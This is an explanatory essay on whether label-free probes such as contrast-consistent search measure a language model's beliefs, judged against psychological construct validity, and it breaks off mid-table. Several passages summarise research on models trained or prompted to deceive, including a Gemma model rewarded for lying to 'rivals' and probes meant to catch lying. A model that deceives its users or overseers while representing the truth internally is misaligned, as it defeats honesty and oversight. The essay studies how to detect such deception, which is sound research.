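# Do label-free probes measure what a language model believes? Construct validity applied to activation directions

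## Activations, probes and the problem of measuring something unseen

A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which researchers can record and analyse. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from the activations without changing the model. Researchers have used probes and similar decoding methods to recover how a model parses sentences and, in a model trained on the board game Othello, the state of the board. A more ambitious use is to infer belief, meaning whether the model takes a statement to be true in some sense that needs defining. Many belief probes are trained on statements that people have labelled true or false. Label-free, or unsupervised, probes are trained without these labels.

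Psychologists have a similar problem, because they can't observe anxiety or intelligence directly and have to infer them from tests. Since the 1950s they have developed ways to check whether a test measures the attribute it is named after. Those checks can be applied to probes with some changes.

### From text to activations

Nearly all these models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, use the prompt "New Orleans is in" to explain what a layer does. A mechanism called attention first moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector for "Orleans" includes information from "New". A small neural network then transforms each token's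 vector separately.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes both steps as additions. Each step computes a new vector and adds it to the existing one, so the activation at layer 20 is the original token vector plus everything the layers up to that point have added. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability.

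An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a ten-token sentence produces 320 activations, or about 1.3 million numbers. Researchers have to choose which activations to use. Information flows only forward through the text, so the vector for "The" in "The earth is round" contains nothing about the rest of the sentence. Belief probes usually take their activation from the last token or very near it, because only the last position has access to the whole sentence.

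### Directions, scores and how to grade them

A direction is a fixed vector with as many entries as an activation. To project an activation onto a direction, we multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add the products. The sum is the score. The two-dimensional example below uses invented activations and two directions, each of length 1.

| Statement | Label | Activation | Score on (0.6, 0.8) | Score on (0.8, −0.6) |
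|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tripoli is in Libya | true | (1, 3) | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Anteaters walk | true | (3, 1) | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Rome is a country | false | (2, 0) | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Hyenas live in fresh water | false | (1, −1) | −0.2 | 1.4 |

For Tripoli, the score on (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.0. A cut-off at 2 puts both true statements on one side and both false ones on the other. This cut-off is a line in the plane, perpendicular to the direction. With 4,096 dimensions the line becomes a hyperplane, and the rest stays the same. The direction (0.8, −0.6) is at right angles to (0.6, 0.8), and its scores don't separate true statements from false ones. It might track something else, such as whether the sentence is about animals. One activation can carry information along many such directions at once.

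A supervised probe finds its direction from labels. Logistic regression, the usual method, chooses the direction and cut-off that bring its outputs as close as possible to the labels. Label-free methods look for structure in the activations themselves. Principal component analysis takes the direction along which the activations vary most, clustering methods sort them into groups, and contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a direction that assigns confident, opposite scores to two opposite answers to the same question. None of these methods determines which end of the direction means "true". Researchers have to decide that afterwards, and evaluations of CCS commonly use whichever orientation agrees better with the labels, so the evaluation depends on labels even though the fitting did not. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) note in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that a CCS probe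 therefore cannot have an accuracy below 50%.

Accuracy is the share of items on the correct side of the cut-off, so it depends on where the cut-off lies. In the table, moving the cut-off from 2 to 0 puts Rome on the wrong side and lowers accuracy from 100% to 75%. AUROC needs no cut-off, because it is the chance that a randomly chosen true item scores above a randomly chosen false one. The table has four pairs of one true and one false statement. The direction (0.6, 0.8) ranks all four pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 1, and (0.8, −0.6) ranks two correctly, for an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level. Reversing (0.6, 0.8) would give an AUROC of 0. An AUROC near 0 therefore means that the probe's scores are closely related to truth but run in the opposite direction.

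### Labels, truth and belief

High accuracy against labels is weaker evidence that a probe measures belief than it appears. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a supervised probe learns most directly to predict the label. The label matches the truth only where the labeller was right, and the model's belief can differ from both. On a statement like "Tripoli is in Libya", all three probably coincide, so a probe that tracks any one of them will do well, but they differ in the cases where a belief probe would be most useful.

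Suppose a model has picked up a popular misconception from its training text. People label the statement false, but a probe that measured belief should score it as true, which would lower the probe's accuracy. Perfect agreement with the labels on questions the model gets wrong would therefore count against the probe. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, discuss a similar problem with a scale for attitudes to the church, whose developers checked it by comparing churchgoers with people who stayed away. The groups should differ, but because attendance is an imperfect indicator of attitude, too clean a separation would have suggested that the scale was measuring attendance.

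Some questions cannot be labelled at all, such as Levinstein and Herrmann's example of whether a $15 minimum wage would raise unemployment. We would like to know what a model believes about such questions, but they cannot go into a supervised training set, which has to consist of settled, unambiguous facts. On settled facts, many other properties line up with truth, such as being commonly believed, easy to verify online or accepted by scientists. Azaria and Mitchell's supervised probes did well on statements about cities, animals and companies, but almost none of these contained a negation, so "true and contains no negation" fitted the data about as well as "true". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated versions of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after they had trained the probes on some negated sentences.

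Safety researchers are most interested in models whose output contradicts what they represent internally. In such cases, even perfectly accurate labels may not establish what a probe has learned, as Jayabahu (2026) shows in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. In the experiment, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a speaker then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, a mid-sized open model, with rewards for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite, until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. On ally trials, the true bit is always the same as the answer the task prescribes. The two therefore have identical labels, and a supervised probe fitted on those trials could be detecting either.

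The two readings predict opposite results on rival trials. At the final layer, averaged over three training runs, the ally-fitted probe's scores had an AUROC of 0.006 when graded against the truth and 0.994 when graded against the prescribed answer. A probe fitted on ally and rival trials together ranked the true bit perfectly (AUROC 1.000) from the same activations, so the information was still there. Someone who mistook the ally-fitted probe for a truth probe might conclude from the 0.006 that the model had hidden or discarded the truth.

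Jayabahu acknowledges two weaknesses in the comparison. The probe with mixed training data had about twice as many examples, some of them labelled rival trials, so separating the labels may not explain the whole improvement. The prompt also states the bit outright, so the probe may be reading a retained copy of the input. Jayabahu claims only that the bit is decodable, not that the model believes it or uses it. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this difference with an analogy. If my uncle is always wrong about stocks, I can forecast well by reversing his advice, but those forecasts are not his opinions, even though they depend entirely on him.

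All of these probes were supervised. Fitting without labels avoids some problems, because labeling mistakes can't enter the fit and the training data can include questions with no known answer. But the ambiguity in Jayabahu's game would remain. A label-free method that divided ally trials neatly into two groups would have divided them by both the true bit and the prescribed answer, and the data could not show which of the two it had found. Researchers who work with truth probes tend to acknowledge this kind of ambiguity. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) concedes that its supervised probes may track coherence or likelihood rather than belief, and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) acknowledges that such probes may not measure "truth".

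### A thermometer in the sun

Psychologists distinguish an instrument's reliability from its validity, and a thermometer hung in direct sunlight shows the difference. Utah State University's *Comparison of Thermistor Shield Types* explains that an unprotected sensor absorbs solar radiation and reads higher than the true air temperature. Two readings taken within a minute will match, and an identical thermometer beside the first will agree with it. The thermometer is highly reliable, meaning that its readings hold steady under changes that should make no difference. But its validity as a measure of air temperature is poor, because the reading partly reflects sunshine.

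The error is easy to miss because sunny afternoons are often warm and the readings track the air temperature reasonably well. More readings of the same kind will not expose it. Readings taken when it is sunny but cold would, as would a second instrument with a different weakness. The university's weather station uses the second method, running two sensors side by side in different kinds of shield.

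Belief, like anxiety, has no true value that we can look up. Cronbach and Meehl call such an attribute a construct, "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a score as a measure of the construct. It applies to the interpretation rather than the instrument. For example, the sunlit thermometer might work quite well as a crude detector of sunshine, even though it misreads the air temperature.

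Temperature again suggests that a measure can become credible without a known true value to check it against. As Cronbach and Meehl tell it, the only standard at first was that some things feel hotter than others, and it was not obvious that a rising column of mercury measured hotness. But the mercury agreed roughly with touch, different observers got the same readings, melting points came out nearly constant, and eventually the kinetic theory explained why mercury expands. By then people trusted the thermometer over their fingers. Human labels could likewise give a belief probe a fallible standard to start from and later set aside, though agreement with touch was only one of the reasons the thermometer became credible.

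The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that answers to a questionnaire can fit a statistical model well without that fit determining what the questionnaire measures. The same applies to label-free probes. If a direction satisfies a probe's fitting criterion almost perfectly, the activations contain a pattern of the required shape, but many properties could produce such a pattern.

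### One model, many statements

Psychological methods need some adjustment here, because test scores in psychology usually vary across people. For example, a few hundred people fill in an anxiety questionnaire, and the psychologist checks whether those with high scores are more anxious. A probing experiment often uses a single model, so the scores vary across statements, across the contexts in which a statement appears, or across checkpoints, which are copies of the model that developers save at different stages of training.

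Adolf, Schuurman and colleagues (2014), in *Measurement invariance within and between individuals*, review evidence that findings from comparisons between people usually do not hold for each person over time. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* gives an example from work by Fisher and colleagues, in which fear and avoidance were positively related in every comparison across people. When individuals were followed over time, however, one subgroup showed no relation, and a few people were more inclined to approach a situation when they were afraid.

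Probes can go wrong in the same way. Even if a direction correctly sorts a thousand statements under one prompt, its score for a given statement may not change when the model's belief about it changes, or may change when only the prompt does. Jayabahu tested a supervised probe on a Llama model instructed to deceive rivals. The probe had perfect accuracy on new ally trials but an AUROC of 0.080 on rival trials.

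Context also strongly affects what models answer. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, gave personality questionnaires to 13 small language models under five personas and varied the prompt's wording without changing its meaning. In most models, rewording the task instruction or changing the symbols for the answer options shifted the answers more than paraphrasing the persona or the question did. For a substantial share of items, these changes explained more of the variation in answers than the personas did. The study used no probes, so it does not show that activation scores are equally fragile, but its results make it unsafe to assume that they are more stable.

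Sample size also means something different here than in a study of people. A thousand sentences of the form "X is a city in Y" are not independent in the way a thousand people can be, and adding more sentences does not increase the number of models studied beyond one.

### Putting the question so that evidence can answer it

Cronbach and Meehl consider an imaginary test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition, and the correlation is consistent with both. They therefore look for cases where the two interpretations predict different results. If the test measures anxiety, its scores should also predict sweating under a threat unrelated to school, and they should be only weakly related to students' career plans.

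For a probe, we can likewise ask when a direction that tracks belief would give different scores from a direction that tracks a correlate of belief.

| Case | Score if the direction tracks belief | Score if it tracks a correlate |
|---|---|---|
| A falsehood that the model has learned as fact | High | Low, if the correlate is what people accept as true |
| A fact the model knows, in very unlikely wording | High | Low, if the correlate is the likelihood of the text |
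| A fact the model knows, stated with "not" | High | Low, if the correlate is "true and contains no negation" |
| A fact the model knows, in a task that calls for lying | Unchanged | Reversed, if the correlate is the prescribed answer |

The right-hand column is fairly easy to fill in. The middle column requires independent grounds for saying what the model believes in each case, which in turn requires some account of what it would mean for a language model to believe something.

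## How contrast-consistent search finds a direction without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), the best-known label-free method. CCS starts from the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. If a model represents truth, some direction in its activations should therefore give "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" opposite scores, and should do the same for any other question the model can answer. Researchers can look for such a direction without knowing the answers.

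"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" proposes contrast-consistent search to avoid two problems with relying on a model's output. A model trained to imitate people may copy their misconceptions, and a model trained to please human raters may learn to make errors that the raters can't detect.

### From questions to centred activations

CCS takes a set of questions with two possible answers and turns each question into a contrast pair, with one text for each answer. For a film review, both texts might ask whether "I loved this movie" is positive or negative, with one ending in "positive" and the other in "negative". The researchers run the model on each text separately and record the activation of the last token, by default in the last layer, without using the model's own answer to the question.

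The two activations in a pair differ for at least two reasons: one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. The answer word would probably have the larger effect if CCS used the raw activations. CCS therefore subtracts the average activation of all the Yes texts from each Yes text's activation, and does the same for the No texts. In the invented example below, each activation has only two numbers, the first depending on the answer word and the second on whether the text is true.

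| Text | True? | Activation | Mean for that answer | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | true | (5, 1) | (5, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? Yes | false | (5, −1) | (5, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Are cats mammals? No | false | (−5, −1) | (−5, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? No | true | (−5, 1) | (−5, 0) | (0, 1) |

The answer word has gone and truth remains, but only because the correct answer is Yes for one question and No for the other. If it were Yes for both, both Yes texts would have the activation (5, 1). Their mean would also be (5, 1), and subtracting it would leave (0, 0), with no trace of truth. (Centring has a further cost: it erases average differences between groups of statements that are centred separately.)

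Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets so that each answer was correct about half the time, which requires labels. In *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, Angsten and Hays (2023) argue that CCS may therefore not be truly unsupervised, and they show that unbalanced data can make it fail. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of imbalance on solutions to maths problems, using Llama 3.1 8B. CCS did significantly worse than on balanced data when every solution in the training set was correct. To their surprise, it did as well or better when every solution was incorrect. The toy example predicts failure in both cases, so subtracting a mean presumably leaves some information about truth in real activations.

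Even with balanced data, this step removes only the answer word. The probe is then likely to find the most prominent remaining difference. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024), CCS implicitly assumes that this difference is knowledge.

### The two losses

The probe projects the centred activation onto a direction θ, adds a constant b and passes the result through a sigmoid. This is the S-shaped function 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number z into one between 0 and 1:

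p(x) = sigmoid(θ · activation(x) + b)

Burns and colleagues interpret p(x) as the probability that the text x is true. If p⁺ is the score of the Yes text and p⁻ the score of the No text, fitting the probe means adjusting θ and b to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

consistency loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence loss = (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero whenever the two scores add up to 1, so on its own it allows a probe that outputs 0.5 for every text and can't distinguish true answers from false ones. The confidence loss penalises that probe, because the smaller score is 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.25. The confidence loss alone would allow a probe that outputs 0 for every text, marking both answers false, but the consistency loss for that probe is 1.

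Suppose the probe gives the Yes text 0.9 and the No text 0.2. The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04. To answer the question, CCS averages its two estimates of the probability that the answer is Yes, p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85. This is above 0.5.

| p⁺ and p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | Averaged score for Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
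| 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 and 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

Fitting starts from a random direction and improves it in small steps. Burns and colleagues repeated this ten times per probe and kept the run with the lowest loss, a choice that also requires no labels.

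The row with 0.4 and 0.4 gives the lowest loss, 0.2, that a probe can reach while ignoring its input. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, used this loss as a baseline and found that CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss on held-out questions. The probes often called both answers true or both false. Their accuracy stayed high because they tended to be more confident when they were right, so the average still fell on the correct side of 0.5. Roger also learned from Burns that the histogram of CCS probabilities in the original paper showed the training data. A CCS score of 0.85 therefore doesn't mean that the model is 85% confident.

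The confidence loss does more than rule out the 0.5 solution. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, fitted probes to Llama-2-7b with one loss at a time, on five datasets where full CCS worked well. Average accuracy ranged from 81% to 100% with the confidence loss alone, and from 60% to 70% with the consistency loss alone. Accuracy with the consistency loss did not recover even when they blocked the 0.5 solution by other means, fixing the length of θ and excluding directions along which the training activations did not vary. Their explanation is that scores only get close to 0 or 1 when projections are large, so the confidence loss favours directions along which the activations vary a lot. In contrast pairs, truth is often among those directions. On these datasets, CCS seems to succeed more because truth is prominent in the activations than because it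 is consistent under negation.

### Which end is true

Reversing the signs of θ and b turns every score p into 1 − p. In the example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, as shown in the last row of the table, and the averaged score falls from 0.85 to 0.15. The reversed probe gives the opposite answer to every question, but its consistency loss is unchanged.

The reversed probe's confidence loss is lower, 0.01 instead of 0.04, for a reason unrelated to truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, explain that the formula gives a lower loss for scores near 0 but not for scores near 1, so it favours low scores in general. They corrected it by taking the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ before squaring. With that change, the probe and its reversal both have a total loss of 0.02, so the fit provides no basis for choosing between them.

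Burns and colleagues used the labels of each test set to choose the more accurate orientation, so the CCS accuracies in their paper cannot fall below 50%. They also described a way to choose it without labels. If the probe puts statements A and B in opposite groups, one of them should be true and the other false, so "A and B" should be false and "A or B" true. The group in which the probe puts "A and B" would then be the false one. They did not test this method, which assumes that the model evaluates compound statements and that the probe can detect the result. More than three years later, Canavan and colleagues still used labels, choosing the orientation with the higher AUROC.

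If a probe's answers are unrelated to the labels, choosing the better orientation raises its expected accuracy on 400 test questions only from 50% to about 52%. But directions in a model's activations are usually related to the labels, and one that agrees with them 25% of the time counts as 75% accurate after reversal. Roger tested CCS probes at their random starting points, before any fitting, and found an average accuracy of about 75% on some of the easier datasets. One of the method's developers replied that going from 75% to 95% still removes four-fifths of the errors. That is true, but the improvement should be measured from 75%, not 50%. A reviewer of Burns's companion essay, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge ..." Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (2022), added that the 50% floor gives CCS an unfair advantage over supervised probes, which sometimes score below chance on new data.

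### Principal components and clusters

Burns and colleagues also tried two simpler methods on the same contrast pairs. If the two texts in a pair differ almost only in whether they are true, subtracting one centred activation from the other should mostly isolate that difference. In the toy example, the result is (0, 2) for the question about cats and (0, −2) for the question about the sum. The principal-component method finds the direction along which these differences vary most, projects each difference onto it and sorts the questions by whether the projection is above or below zero.

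The clustering variant looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight clumps. It minimises this ratio:

(variance of the scores below zero + variance of the scores above zero) / variance of all the scores

Burns and colleagues preferred a ratio because variance alone depends on scale. Stretching a direction would affect the principal components but not the ratio, and it can leave the model's behaviour unchanged if later layers compensate. Neither the principal-component variant nor the clustering variant uses the consistency or confidence loss. They averaged 70.1% and 70.2% accuracy, respectively, about a point below CCS.

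Schouten and Bloem show algebraically how the principal-component variant can go wrong. Along any direction, the variance of the differences equals the variance of the Yes scores plus the variance of the No scores, minus twice their covariance. The covariance is strongly negative when the two scores in a pair move in opposite directions, as they should for truth. But a direction can also have the largest variance of differences just because scores along it vary a lot. Schouten and Bloem therefore kept only the covariance term and looked for the direction that makes it most negative. This problem has an exact solution, so the result doesn't depend on a random starting point. With activations taken from the full stop at the end of statements about cities, their probe was 99% accurate and the principal-component probe was 51% accurate. The exact method almost exactly matched the accuracy of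 CCS where all 30 random starts of CCS gave similar results, and generally fell between the best and worst CCS runs where the results varied widely.

### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets covering sentiment, news topics, story endings, reading comprehension, entailment and common sense. They took 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest) and used about nine prompts per dataset. The models are small and old by 2026 standards.

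"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" compared CCS with two other methods. The first was zero-shot prediction, which uses the model's output probabilities to choose between the two answers. A calibrated version shifts the cut-off until half the predictions fall on each side. The second was a supervised probe, logistic regression on the same activations, which was used as a ceiling.

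| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Supervised ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

The averages leave out the sixth model, T0, whose training included nine of the ten datasets. On T0, CCS scored 77.6% and calibrated zero-shot scored 90.5%.

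Many people were surprised at the time that a method without labels did this well. However, most of the four-point lead over zero-shot comes from T5, and without T5 the average lead is a little under two points. Burns and colleagues report that the lead is highly statistically significant, but their test treats the questions as the sample, so it doesn't account for variation between models, and there were only five models.

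CCS was also less sensitive to the choice of prompt. The standard deviation of its accuracy across prompts averaged 3.2 points, compared with 6.9 for plain zero-shot and 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot.

Burns and colleagues fitted CCS on each dataset and tested it on all the others to see whether it was relying on features specific to individual datasets. For most datasets, accuracy was close to that of a probe fitted and tested on the same data. A probe fitted on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% across datasets, slightly better than probes fitted and tested on the same dataset. Roger later fitted one probe to all the datasets that a model could solve and found no significant loss in accuracy compared with separate probes.

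Two details make the transfer results harder to interpret. The researchers centred the activations separately for each dataset, which partly adapted the probe to its new data. They also describe choosing the orientation for "a given test set". If they did this for every target dataset, a direction that pointed towards truth in film reviews and away from it in news topics would have counted as successful transfer.

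In the experiment closest to the paper's purpose, Burns and colleagues tried to make a model say false things by starting each prompt with a list of absurdly answered questions, including the claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. They hoped the model would imitate the wrong answers while still representing the right ones. On UnifiedQA, calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

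This is weaker evidence than it appears because, according to a footnote in the paper, a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect. The drop may simply reflect an unusual prompt. Many of UnifiedQA's most probable next words were numbers, apparently because several answers in the prefix were numbers. The researchers took this as some evidence that the model was imitating false text, but to me it looks more like distraction than like a model giving answers that it represents as false.

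CCS's robustness to the prefix also depended on the model and on which activations it used. UnifiedQA has an encoder that reads the text and a decoder that writes the answer. CCS was robust with encoder activations, but with decoder activations its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, about as much as zero-shot accuracy fell. The prefix barely affected most of the other models' outputs. On DeBERTa, it lowered CCS accuracy by 3.1 points and zero-shot accuracy by 0.8.

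A separate test better supports the idea that CCS does more than recover a model's output. Burns and colleagues took a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in masked words, gave it Amazon reviews with nothing masked, and put the answer word in the middle of the prompt instead of at the end. The output at the last token should then contain little information about sentiment. Predictions from that output were 71.6% accurate, compared with 93.7% for CCS.

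### What the paper claims for the direction

Taken together, these results support several distinct claims about what a CCS score measures, some of which the paper only implies.

| Claim | Evidence in the paper | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Few features besides truth are consistent under negation | A conceptual argument | Many other features may be consistent too |
| The direction tracks truth across tasks | Transfer between datasets | The datasets share some other feature |
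| The direction does not just reflect the model's output | The prefix test and the DeBERTa test | It reflects some other internal feature |
| Scores depend little on the prompt | A smaller spread in accuracy across prompts | The probe measures something else reliably |
| Truth is prominent enough for different methods to find | Similar accuracy from principal components and clustering | The methods share the same contrast pairs |
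| The scores reveal what the model believes or knows | All of the above | The model represents what people would say |

Farquhar and colleagues later proved that a probe for any yes-or-no property of the questions can minimise the CCS loss. They also found that CCS and principal component analysis give similar predictions.

Burns was more careful about the last claim than many later users of the method. The paper puts "beliefs" and "knowledge" in quotation marks. In the companion essay, Burns says the results do not show that existing models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense, or that CCS can separate what a model believes from what a human would say. Burns guessed that the models of 2022 might represent only what a human would say. By contrast, *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) introduces CCS as a way to extract "latent factual beliefs"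 and says its score can be interpreted as "the model's internal estimate of the truth".

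## Belief as the construct: what a valid probe would have to measure

Anyone who calls a CCS score a model's estimate of the truth assumes some view of what it takes to measure something nobody can observe. Psychologists have disagreed about this since the 1950s. Three of their accounts matter here because each would require different evidence about a belief probe.

### A construct defined by its laws

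Cronbach and Meehl held that we explain what an unobservable attribute is by stating the laws it takes part in. They called the interlocking set of laws a nomological network. Its laws can relate observable things to one another, the attribute to observable things, or the attribute to other unobservable attributes. The laws can be statistical and the network can be sketchy, but at least one law has to involve something observable.

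Their imaginary anxiety test shows how the evidence builds up. Besides the correlation with sweating palms, they supposed that its scores correlated 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense each student was, 0.55 with how much the students' thinking suffered under painful electric shocks, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. They also supposed that the scores were almost unrelated to social class or career aims. Each correlation alone would be weak evidence, but together they are hard to explain unless the test measures anxiety, provided that the current theory of anxiety predicts the same pattern.

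The same paper gives a messier, real example. Psychologists built one scale of a well-known personality questionnaire to pick out hospital patients diagnosed as psychopathic. Researchers later found high scorers among hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, and pupils who went on to drop out of high school. It is hard to name one kind of behaviour that all these people share, yet clinicians who knew the questionnaire could guess the results in advance. Cronbach and Meehl concluded that the clinicians were relying on a network, even if nobody had written it down properly.

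But people with different networks can draw opposite conclusions from the same data. If one psychologist counts only open assault as aggressiveness and another also counts repressed hostility, the same result may persuade the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it doesn't. "Belief" can cause the same problem, because some people use the word for whatever a model would assert when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, and others for whatever guides its decisions. On this account, anyone who proposes a belief probe should first write down how its scores ought to relate to the model's answers, to other probes and to features that shouldn't matter.

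### Validity as an argument

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, treated validity as a property of what scores mean and the actions people base on them, so the same test could support one conclusion and not another. The current American professional standards for testing similarly define validity in a way that treats interpretation and use as one idea, which Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, counts as progress.

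Messick described two ways for the interpretation of a test to fail. The test may be too narrow and miss part of the construct, or too broad and also measure other things. A probe would have both faults if it worked only on statements about cities and its scores also rose with the cheerfulness of the text.

Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, turned this view into a procedure. The researcher writes out each inference that leads from the score to the final conclusion, then collects evidence for the inferences that look weakest. For a label-free probe meant to catch a model lying, the chain might run like this:

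1. The score depends on what the text says, and not on the answer word or the layout of the prompt.
2. It depends, more specifically, on whether the model takes the text to be true.
3. This remains so for subjects that were absent from the fitting data.
4. It remains so when the model has been trained or told to mislead.
5. A large gap between the score and the model's answer is therefore a good enough reason to distrust the answer.

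Kane complained that, without such a list, test developers gathered whatever evidence was easy to get and made quick progress without knowing whether they were headed in the right direction. For probes, the easy evidence is accuracy on labelled questions. It is relevant to steps 1 and 3, but the doubtful steps are 2 and 4, and high accuracy does little to support either. Step 5 depends on the stakes. Someone using a probe to choose between two answers to a trivia question can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable in deciding whether to release a model.

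### An attribute that exists and causes the score

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, thought that psychologists had overcomplicated validity. On their definition, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They wanted researchers to study how the attribute produces the score rather than how it relates to other attributes. *The end of construct validity* (Borsboom, Cramer and colleagues, 2009) returned to treating validity as a property of the instrument rather than of the interpretation of its scores, as most working researchers had always assumed.

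For a belief probe to be valid, the model must have beliefs, and changing a belief must change the score. The score is calculated from the activation, so moving the activation along the probe's direction changes the score. But that movement might be caused by the belief or by something that usually accompanies it, such as the model's representation of what people tend to say.

### Which account suits language models?

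Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues for Cronbach and Meehl's account. The paper is about capabilities such as reasoning and the benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, that developers use to compare models. Freiesleben objects to the causal account because nobody has shown what it would be for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, as opposed to behaving in ways that resemble reasoning. Researchers who study the inner workings of models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, like addition or the Golden Gate Bridge. Freiesleben considers it too restrictive to stop speaking of capabilities until they find more, because such talk helps people describe and predict what models do. Treating a capability as nothing more than the behaviour would turn the causal account into a network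 of correlations, because a model's behaviour on one task doesn't cause its behaviour on another.

Freiesleben's objection to Messick and Kane is milder. Their approach helps people justify how they use a score but does little to help them work out what the construct is. Kane also relied on networks for theoretical constructs. That leaves the network account, which defines a construct by its relations and doesn't require anyone to find it inside the model first.

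Defenders of the causal account have a good reply, which Freiesleben quotes from Borsboom: "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." Two different attributes can occupy the same place in a network. Freiesleben answers that psychologists' networks are sparse because giving the same people dozens of tests is laborious, whereas we can run as many as we like on a model. More tests help to eliminate rival attributes, but mainly those somebody has already thought of.

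The reply is stronger for probes than for benchmarks. A benchmark records only answers, so a claim about reasoning can be just a convenient summary of behaviour. The claim that a direction at layer 20 carries the model's beliefs implies that something exists inside the model, and researchers can test it by altering the activation and observing the output. Freiesleben's main reason for setting the causal account aside, that the inner attribute is inaccessible, is therefore much weaker for probes.

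The accounts can be combined, as Freiesleben acknowledges. The nomological network would give the construct its meaning, and causal work would test whether anything in the model corresponds to it. This seems sensible for belief. In psychology, *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* instead proposes replacing networks with pragmatic theories and judging those theories by how well they explain. A theory that explained model belief well would be useful, but none exists yet, and a list of predictions is a more modest place to start.

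### Belief and five things that resemble it

Herrmann and Levinstein look for a mechanism by which a model marks a sentence as true or false, or as more or less likely to be true, and then uses that mark, along with other information, to work out what to output. If we define belief this way, a model that believes a statement must both represent it as true and use that representation when producing its output.

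Several properties other than belief would give similar scores on most test questions. In an invented case that separates them, Ann Cole becomes mayor of the town of Harwick in 2024, a model's training text ends in 2025, and Cole loses office in 2026. The model names Cole when asked who the mayor is, and addresses the letter to Mayor Cole when asked to draft one to the town hall. A prompt then tells the model to play a resident who is convinced that Cole never won the election, and presents the statement "Of Harwick the mayoralty is Cole's."

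If the model still believes that Cole is mayor, a belief probe should give this statement a high score. A direction that tracks any of the rival properties below should give it a low score.

| Rival | Why the score would be low | A change that would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Cole has lost office | Cole wins the next election |
| What most people believe | The town knows that Cole lost | A false report convinces the town that Cole is back |
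| What the simulated character believes | The resident thinks Cole never won | The resident becomes a supporter of Cole |
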